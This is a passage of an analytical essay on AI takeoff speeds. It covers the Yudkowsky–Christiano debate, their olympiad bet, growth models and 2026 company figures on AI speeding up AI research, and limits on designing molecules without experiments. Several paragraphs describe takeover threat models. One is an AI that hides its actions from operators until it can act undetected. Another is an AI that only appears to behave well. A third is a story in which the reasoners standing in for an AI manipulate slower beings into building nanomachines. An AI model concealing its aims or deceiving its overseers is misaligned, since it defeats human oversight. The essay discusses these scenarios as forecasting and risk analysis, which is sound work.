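Yudkowsky's main counterexample is again the difference between chimpanzees and humans, which *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* notes arose in a geologically short time. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase changed little while the second led to spaceships.

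Alexander also compared the timescales of evolution and AI, while admitting that the comparison was very forced. Going from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of the history of AI, which he dates from 1955, is about one year. An AI as clever as a chimpanzee probably couldn't double the world economy, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

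Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, which depended little on their skill with technology. Simple changes that would have made them much better with technology could therefore go unused for a long time. AI companies do care about how useful their systems are, so they should make simple changes that increase usefulness as soon as they can. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales leap from nothing to millions, but few companies would make that mistake.

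Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for engineering either. It selected them for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the resulting brain was good enough to build nuclear power stations. He concludes that a fairly small change to a mind can add many abilities at once. Christiano's explanation leaves that possibility open, but gives a reason to think that AI developers would reach those abilities in smaller steps.

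Christiano argued that the more probable his own explanation of the human case was beforehand, the less that case should move anyone towards Yudkowsky's view. Suppose that intelligence improves smoothly when someone works on it directly, and let *p* be the chance that evolution would still have produced a sudden jump by neglecting useful abilities. Even if the jump were certain on Yudkowsky's view, it would be only 1/*p* times as likely on his view as on Christiano's. If *p* is one half, someone who gave Yudkowsky's view a 20 per cent chance should move to 33 per cent at most. If *p* is one in twenty, the limit is 83 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks that explanations made to excuse the few awkward facts often deserve a low *p*.

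A commenter on the post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that simple changes must have made apes much better at culture, since humans would hardly have evolved otherwise, and that the better question is whether AI researchers would overlook changes as simple and as powerful. Researchers do sometimes miss simple improvements. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but researchers didn't show until 2022 that large language models did far better on arithmetic problems when asked to think step by step. That was an unusually simple improvement for a busy field to miss. But it didn't make a weak model superintelligent, and everyone else could use it the same week.

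The analogy is also weaker if Hanson is right that people owe their advantage mainly to inherited knowledge, because language models have already gained much of that advantage from human writing. Another gain of the same size may be possible, but the human case would no longer give a specific reason to expect it.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines Christiano's reply about selection in detail, and its writer ended up thinking a very fast takeoff only slightly more likely. The post also points out that even Christiano's gradual takeoff is much faster than mainstream opinion expects, so settling the dispute might change little about safety research. That seems right for much technical work, but the dispute still matters to the doom scenario, which requires a world that has had almost no warning.

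### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021, Yudkowsky answered Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* passage by passage and then argued with him for several hours in an online chat. In the published transcript, each spends much of the time trying to find out what the other expects. Yudkowsky's forecast for world output was that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

He accepted that earlier and weaker systems would exist, but he doubted that they would be proportionately useful. An hour before Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction, a pile that could almost do so produced very little power. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. He asked where he could find a company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 per cent of Amazon's value, or a currency from the year before Bitcoin with a tenth of its transactions.

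The two commercial examples, Amazon and Bitcoin, are weaker than the physical ones. Both benefited from already having many users, which can turn a small advantage into a huge one, so their size is poor evidence of how much better they worked than what came before.

Yudkowsky had a better argument, which was about concealment. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but it can act once it is confident of hiding everything. Its ability to hide may improve smoothly, but its behaviour would change suddenly. This argument doesn't require a leap in intelligence, and the evidence about past inventions doesn't count against it, because those inventions couldn't choose when to act.

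Christiano's best argument was that if a self-improving system could take off in a day, a system some years earlier could have taken off in a month, so the takeoff would have begun with the earlier system. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and its impact might then double in about a year. The next doublings might take six months and then three. If the times kept halving, the whole takeoff would last two years, but it would start slowly enough for people to follow.

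Yudkowsky again answered with the nuclear pile. The reaction dies out when *k* is just below 1, so a mediocre self-improver may do almost nothing. That is true, but a pile just above the threshold also grows slowly. If Fermi's pile had run at 1.0003 instead of 1.0006, its intensity would have taken roughly twice as long to double. An AI project whose *k* rose gradually should therefore improve itself slowly for a while, and its staff could see this happening. That period could be too short to matter if *k* rose suddenly, perhaps because somebody gave the program a hundred times as many chips. Christiano himself thought a hard takeoff very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

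They also disagreed about whether heavy investment would leave any large improvements undiscovered. Christiano imagined an industry that had already put trillions of dollars into AI, so that nobody could find a large, cheap improvement that everyone else had missed. He thought DeepMind's AlphaGo had surprised people because a large laboratory had entered a field where single programmers had been setting the records. Yudkowsky called Christiano's picture a world without secrets. He said a trillion dollars might go into AI in general while the dangerous prototype came from a neglected part of the field, as the Wright Flyer came from outside the main business of making vehicles.

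Christiano made a side prediction that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used in AI, couldn't keep charging about ten times what they cost to make, and that its shares would fall relative to other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Competition can take a long time to wear down a lead, even when everyone knows how profitable it is.

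Christiano and Yudkowsky had great trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano expected Codex, OpenAI's newly released code-writing program, to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if most programmers adopted it within two. They considered a bet on 10 per cent growth in world output in one year, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world ended.

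Christiano reasonably complained that if Yudkowsky says events keep proving him right, he should be able to say beforehand what he expects. Yudkowsky's view is mainly about what happens after AI crosses a threshold, and it is consistent with almost any course of progress before that. The view may still be true, but neither years of smooth progress nor an occasional surprise should much change how likely we think it is.

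### The olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found one disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school pupils. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would win a gold medal by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky had given at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any contest through 2025.

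Christiano said in advance that if he lost, he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50, because a win by an AI would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limited progress more than the steady growth of models did. He also said Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, since Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, and log₂ 2 is 1. If no AI had won, Christiano would have gained log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, which takes a 30 per cent belief to 46 per cent, roughly in line with his figure of 50.

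In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who said that its experimental language model followed the same rules as the students, working in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet. Some people had been unsure whether the AI had to exist before the contest or only by the end of the year, but a commenter on Christiano's post reports that the prediction market paid out on yes and that Christiano confirmed it.

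Yudkowsky therefore won the bet, and Christiano had been too confident. It is less clear how much the result reveals about takeoff. Christiano had warned that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that few people had invested in automated proof. He expected smooth progress mainly in crowded, well-funded fields. He was also uneasy that most people in deep learning would probably take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, which they could do without sharing Yudkowsky's theory of takeoff.

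The result wasn't much of a jump either. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that both models solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and that these five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved, and both models failed on it, as Christiano had expected AI to do on the hardest problem. The wager's outcome is good evidence that he underestimated the pace of AI in mathematics, but it is only slight evidence about whether AI will leap from weak to overwhelming, so a move from 30 to 50 per cent seems too large.

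### Where a warning would appear

Kokotajlo objects to Christiano's test for a different reason. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that world output is a bad measure of takeoff because people could lose control of AI well before growth accelerates. Output depends on how widely people use AI, but a single AI in one laboratory could become good enough at hacking or persuasion to be unstoppable while most firms had not yet adopted the previous year's model.

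Yudkowsky argued that regulation could cause such a delay. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend far longer getting permission to sell it. Better self-driving software can't raise output until governments allow it on the roads, whereas an AI could attack people without government approval. Christiano replied that factories, solar panels and data centres leave plenty of room for growth, and that it would be odd if every country refused to build them.

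Large differences in AI's abilities can also have little effect on measured output. Suppose AI makes half of what people buy almost free and the other half only slightly cheaper. The whole basket then costs about half what it did, whether the first half became ten times cheaper or ten thousand times cheaper.

These problems explain why recent progress hasn't ended the argument. Some LessWrong readers think Christiano's slow takeoff has begun. AI systems that most people would once have called general intelligence now help programmers and mathematicians, and they arrived through a series of somewhat better versions. Others reply that his own test suggests a fast takeoff, because superintelligence now seems closer and output is still growing by about 3 per cent a year. If the first one-year doubling began in late 2030, output would have to grow by an average of 19 per cent a year from late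 2026 for the takeoff to count as slow. But in the tripling example, growth was only 2 per cent three years before AI caught up with people, so an ordinary growth rate in 2026 can't rule out either a slow or a fast takeoff.

The record since 2018 favours Christiano on the narrower question of whether weaker versions come first. Laboratories have sold or published a series of imperfect language models, and nobody has gone from a useless prototype to an overwhelming one. But Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky were right to doubt that the economy would be the place to look for warning. Even in a gradual takeoff, people who wait for growth figures to show that AI has become dangerous could wait too long. They would do better to watch what the newest systems can do inside the laboratories.

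People would also have to interpret a warning correctly. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that partly understands its situation and begins to avoid actions its operators would object to. He expected the operators to be pleased that it had learned to behave.

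## What do growth models and current measurements say about AI speeding up AI research?

Yudkowsky never estimated *k*, the number of further improvements that each improvement to an AI would set off. Economists and forecasters have since tried to estimate a very similar quantity, usually with economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of how research produces new technology. In 2026 they also began to get useful figures from inside the AI companies, where an acceleration would appear first.

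### A model of self-improving software

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research that goes into improving it. Leaving out a constant, the model is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*l*

The exponent *b* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. If *b* is 0, a steady research effort improves software by the same percentage every year. If *b* is 1, the same effort adds the same amount every year, so the percentage gain falls. If the exponent *l* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because they sometimes solve the same problem twice.

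While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI instead does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so *R* is proportional to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*+*l*), and dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *A*^(*l*−*b*). Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*l*−*b*).

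Forecasters usually write this in terms of the returns to research, *r* = *l*/*b*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(*b*(1−*r*)) times as long as the last. Progress therefore speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1, even with AI doing all the work. I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion doesn't follow if ideas become hard enough to find.

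Take *b* = 1, and suppose that the first doubling after AI takes over the research lasts four months. A thousandfold improvement needs ten doublings:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 10 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 1 year 11 months |
| 3 | 0.25 | 5 months |

With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 7.7 times the first one, so in the model the software becomes infinitely good after 31 months. But the model would stop applying as the software got close to the best that the chips could run.

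A value of *r* just above 1 therefore gives a runaway process, but not necessarily a fast takeoff. Almost two years is long enough for rivals and governments to notice. A thousandfold improvement within a few months requires either an *r* of around 3 or a much faster start. If there were enough AI researchers for the first doubling to take two weeks, *r* = 1.2 would give a thousandfold improvement in twelve weeks. From the same start, even *r* = 0.7 would give it in about fourteen months, although progress would be slowing throughout. The initial speed therefore matters as much as whether *r* is above or below 1, though most of the argument has been about *r*.

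### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet seen AI do all of a company's research, so forecasters estimate *r* from the years when people did it. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to a third each year, which means efficiency has tripled. They take research effort at the leading companies to have tripled each year too, so *r* is 1.

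That result depends heavily on which estimate of software progress is used. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that all software improvements combined yield a tenfold gain a year, and another that training methods for small models improve only 1.5-fold a year. With research effort still tripling, the first would make *r* about 2.1 and the second about 0.4.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares the published figures. The central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision (from two separate estimates), and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around them include 1. The language model estimate comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They found a runaway plausible on the face of it but thought their measures of both research effort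 and its results were very imperfect.

Tom Davidson has turned such estimates into forecasts. In 2023 he forecast a takeoff lasting a few years, using a model that let spending and chip production grow during that time. At Forethought he has since studied the more extreme case in which only software improves. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, published the same year, he and Thomas Houlden used a wider range, from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten.

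Three years of progress in one would be a great shock, but it is far slower than Yudkowsky's scenario of a week. The forecast depends heavily on how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, which Davidson and Houlden estimated by asking people to guess. Replying to comments on LessWrong, one of them accepted that their range was much too narrow and that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also make a low limit, and so a much smaller explosion, more likely.

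### Does falling research productivity settle the matter?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement would accelerate at all. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that proponents make an extraordinary claim about growth without strong enough evidence to support it. One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

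This is a strong reply to Good's "unquestionably", but the growth model already includes it. Falling productivity means that *b* is above 0, and an acceleration only requires *b* to be smaller than *l*. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, research productivity fell sharply, but more slowly than the technology improved. Over the roughly four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That puts *r* for chips at around 5.

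A high *r* for chips doesn't imply a high *r* for software. Researchers have also used up some of software's easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and matching model size to the amount of data. But to show that self-improvement would die out, a critic has to show that *r* is below 1, not just that research is getting harder. The chess estimate is some evidence that *r* is below 1, while the estimate for language models is evidence against it.

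Thorstad has a stronger argument that better inputs don't bring equal gains in intelligence. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. Language models follow a similar pattern on many tests. So even a thousandfold improvement in software efficiency might raise ability by only a modest number of steps. A firm conclusion is hard to draw, because nobody knows how many steps separate today's systems from one that could carry out the scenario.

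### Would the AI researchers run out of chips?

So far, the model has left out experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a great deal of computing power. If AI added a million researchers but the number of chips stayed the same, most of those researchers might be left waiting for experiments to finish.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and computing power, and AI multiplies the thinking by 100 while computing power stays fixed. Research output then rises thirtyfold if σ is 2 and tenfold if σ is 1. If σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no amount of extra thinking could more than double it.

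Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how the conditions for a runaway depend on σ. When σ is above 1, a runaway still requires *r* to exceed 1. When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and software can explode only if *b* is negative, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. They consider a negative *b* fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

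They estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using much more of it per employee, as they would if it could easily replace people. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that the bottleneck hardly matters.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ again, counting frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. Because leading models keep growing, an experiment near the frontier needs more computing power every year, and its price had risen faster than wages even though each calculation had become cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

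The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, since an idea that helps a small model can fail on a large one. But it relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. This keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which is a poor basis for estimating what happens when that number changes. They had only 27 observations in all, and say it isn't obvious which version is right.

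AI researchers might also get around the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage like this would raise research output without removing the limit on it. But if AI kept getting better at predicting full-size results from small tests, that limit would keep rising. More money would also buy more chips, though making them takes much longer than changing software.

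The estimates of *r* also have a less familiar problem. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that training methods have improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some of what looks like better software therefore helps only on ever larger training runs. In the extreme case, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could keep inventing better methods and gain nothing from them until they got more chips.

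This is the strongest objection to a runaway driven by software alone, because it doesn't depend on a disputed estimate of σ. All the evidence for a high *r* comes from years when the number of chips was growing quickly. The runaway scenario assumes that software would have improved at about the same rate without that rapid growth.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Far more people have read *AI 2027* than any of these papers. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published it in April 2025 as a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They accompanied it with a quantitative forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers.

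Part of that forecast extrapolated the "time horizon", a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50 per cent of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In one version of the forecast, each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

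The physicist titotal criticised this forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). One objection was that the result hardly depended on how good AI was to begin with. If the first doubling takes four and a half months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, even infinitely many doublings would take less than four years. If AI needed ten more doublings to match the best programmers, it would get there in 29 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need twenty doublings, but it would arrive only ten months later.

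Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose this kind of curve because an AI that can finish any task a person can finish has an unlimited time horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. That reasoning seems right, but it doesn't show when the growth will start to speed up or why each doubling should take 10 per cent less time than the last. titotal complained that readers had mistaken a guess about the curve's shape for a result of careful modelling.

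Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, accepted several of titotal's corrections. He didn't think they changed the overall picture much, and argued that people have to plan around some estimate of when powerful AI will arrive, even if every model is poor. In December 2025, the group replaced the model with a new one that put the full automation of coding later, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

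The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. If progress continued at that pace, the events that *AI 2027* placed at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

This is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, and sceptics who expected AI to stall did worse. But titotal's criticism of the model still applies. The predictions for 2025 were mostly about continued progress under human direction, so a good first year gives little support to the forecast of much faster progress later, when AI does most of the research.

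### What the companies have measured

Cunningham and colleagues offer the most direct test of whether a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, one that would continue without adding people or chips. Two of them work at METR, which says it is interested because assessing risks from advanced AI requires forecasting what future systems will be able to do (METR, 2026).

The test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Based on past models, a doubling of software efficiency adds about four and a half points. If *r* is 1, those points have to double the amount of research that gets done to produce the next doubling. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point would have to increase research effort by about 15 per cent.

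To estimate how much each point currently adds, they compared two of Anthropic's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies couldn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude Mythos Preview, another model from 2026, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

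Even the 9 per cent is probably too high. People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. Faster coding also speeds up only part of AI research.

However, 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points may be worth much more than the first ones, because an AI that can finish a job without help saves far more time than one that needs constant correction. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

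In a paper published at the end of October 2026, Tadepalli reaches a less reassuring result with a different model. He objects that the usual model treats the quantity of researchers as a substitute for their quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as a list of tasks, some of which AI can do and others that only people can do.

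A runaway then requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks while also doing its own tasks with less and less computing power. If only its efficiency improves, the human tasks limit the speed of research. For example, if people must do a tenth of the work and no task can substitute for another, research can never go more than ten times faster. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more of them, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

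Tadepalli estimates the first kind of progress from time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes just under half of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then assumes that research tasks differ in difficulty only by their length, and that their lengths have the same distribution as those of METR's 96 test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. He estimates the return on this kind of progress at 3.45, well above the 1 that a runaway requires. His estimate for the return on efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

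When he varied all his inputs at random within plausible ranges, 49 per cent of cases had both returns above 1. That figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the growth of efficiency, which alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. He warns against reading it as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

The 3.45 figure is probably too generous. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a way to mark the answer, whereas a researcher often has to decide what is worth trying and may wait months to learn whether it worked. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so his result assumes that a shortage of it wouldn't hold back research, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied.

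Most of the other evidence from 2026 consists of figures reported by the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared its models' decisions with those of its researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for 2025 models.

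In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The share was below 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. As Tadepalli describes, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic's own models helped make the ratings, and outsiders can't check them because the company released only the totals.

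A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast, but its effect on the speed of research could still be small. If people no longer had to spend any time on 26 per cent of the work and could put all their effort into the rest, they would finish about 35 per cent faster. For research to go twice as fast in this way, AI would have to take over half of the work. The rise is therefore consistent with what Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, where it found no sustained twofold acceleration.

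OpenAI's figures show how much AI labour the company is using. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

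These numbers measure inputs to research, not its results. Lines of code are hardly a better measure of progress, since an AI can write a lot of unneeded code. The technology writer Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the intelligence explosion was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. It may be too early to tell, because work that agents did in August wouldn't affect a released model for some months. But if companies keep adding AI labour at this rate through 2027 and progress doesn't speed up, that will be good evidence for a bottleneck.

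The available figures suggest that AI is speeding up AI research by a useful amount and that the effect is growing, but that it isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. They would be little help in predicting the sudden jump that Steven Byrnes expects in *Foom & Doom 1*, because that jump would come from a new kind of AI that needs much less computing power.

### Faster progress at what?

Progress in AI research could run away without the same happening in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. AI might become superb at optimising code, because a program can immediately measure whether a change has made the code faster. It could then repeatedly improve AI software without getting much better at tasks whose answers are hard to check.

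The loop could also run out of things to improve. If training a model takes two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, then even making that process free would only halve the cost of training. Code that already gets most of the performance its chips can deliver also has little room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until it is limited by tasks AI can't yet help with.

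*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed 2026) also questions the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after companies automate AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The leading companies have concentrated on coding and AI research, so their systems may improve most on the tests the companies use to guide that work.

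The gap between narrow and broad abilities may not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI trying to do well on benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field. But it would still need some examples. An AI can test new software in seconds on the chips it already has, but the scenario also requires it to design working molecular machines, and a computer can check a new molecule that way only if its simulation of the chemistry is good enough.

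## How much can a superintelligence work out without experiments?

In the scenario's second step, the AI designs molecular machines mostly by thinking. People who design something new usually expect the first version to fail, and find out what they missed by testing it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would do some testing too, but think it would not take very long. Whether they are right depends on how much an AI could learn from existing data and how accurately it could calculate the rest.

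### Gravity from three frames of video

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on this subject is a short story from 2008, *That Alien Message*. In it, the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have collected about four million bits, which seem to form an image of objects in a universe with different physics. Another image arrives ten years later, and then another. The third lets people correct their theory of how the objects move, and the fourth adds little. Much later, people realise that the senders are slow and not very bright. They study the senders' psychology, get onto their internet and pay one of them to mix vials that arrive in the mail, which produces the first nanomachines.

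In Yudkowsky's story, humanity plays the part of the AI. His moral is that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might need only one frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass. The AI might prefer Newton's theory, with Einstein's "still a hypothesis under direct consideration".

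For the people in the story, half a billion years pass during three of the senders' days. They therefore think about 60 billion times faster than the senders, and their whole civilisation has ten years to study each frame. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person, as in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, would have about nine hours between the frames of an ordinary video.

In 2023, titotal replied that too many theories would fit so few frames. At thirty frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. The AI could see the apple speeding up, but it couldn't check that the acceleration was constant, because any three positions fit some constant acceleration. A few more frames would show whether it was constant, but not what caused it. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything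 through some unseen property like electric charge. To prefer Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, the AI would have to assume that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple was out of view.

A video of two falling apples would even seem to count against Newton, since the apples wouldn't visibly move towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two masses in 1798, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. General relativity would be even harder to detect. At the Earth's surface, its predictions differ from Newton's by around one part in a billion, so over a two-centimetre fall they differ by less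 than the width of an atom.

titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and a field of grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither theory of gravity, so no amount of thought could have found general relativity in those two images.

Yudkowsky's claim is still partly defensible as he worded it. The equations of general relativity are short, so an AI that listed possible laws of physics in order of simplicity might reach them fairly early. But it would have no reason to pick them over the other theories on its list. As titotal says, a monkey at a typewriter could type Newton's equation without having deduced anything.

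Yudkowsky's story supports the claim that people use data inefficiently, which is very probably true. In principle, each new bit can be expected to rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities. An ideal reasoner using Solomonoff induction would consider every theory that a computer could simulate, give simpler ones more weight, and update on each bit. No real computer could do this. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence would fall far short of this ideal.

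A small amount of data may not be enough, however intelligent the AI studying it. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on, for example, contains almost no information. Yudkowsky accepts this principle, writing that a bit can't reveal anything about a quantity it isn't correlated with. He and titotal disagree about how often an AI's existing data will contain the information it needs.

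titotal also points out that a real AI wouldn't have to rediscover gravity, because it could read about it on Wikipedia. The harder problem is to work out what the known laws imply for a machine that nobody has built.

### Calculating what molecules will do

The behaviour of molecules follows from an equation that Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, but an exact solution has to account for every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. If you divide space into ten points in each of its three directions, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million combinations of positions, and *N* electrons have 10^(3*N*). One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them, so writing down their state would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

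Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), replaces the separate electrons with their overall density, which needs only 1,000 numbers on the same grid however many electrons there are. Its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons. titotal compares a simple version of DFT with a more accurate method whose computing time grows as the fourth power. If 100 electrons take a minute with the first method and 100 minutes with the second, then 10,000 electrons take two years with the first and 19,000 years with the second. A small protein has several thousand electrons, not counting the water around it.

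Neither method is exact. titotal gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED. The simple version of DFT often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two, and the slower method was still 8 per cent off for diamond, one of the simplest crystals.

Small errors in energy can ruin a prediction about a chemical reaction. Molecules must get over an energy barrier to react, and the reaction rate is roughly proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier and *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. Barriers calculated with common versions of DFT are often off by about 0.2 electronvolts, which changes the predicted rate by a factor of more than 2,000. If two reactions compete and their barriers differ by less than the error, the calculation may be wrong about which is faster.

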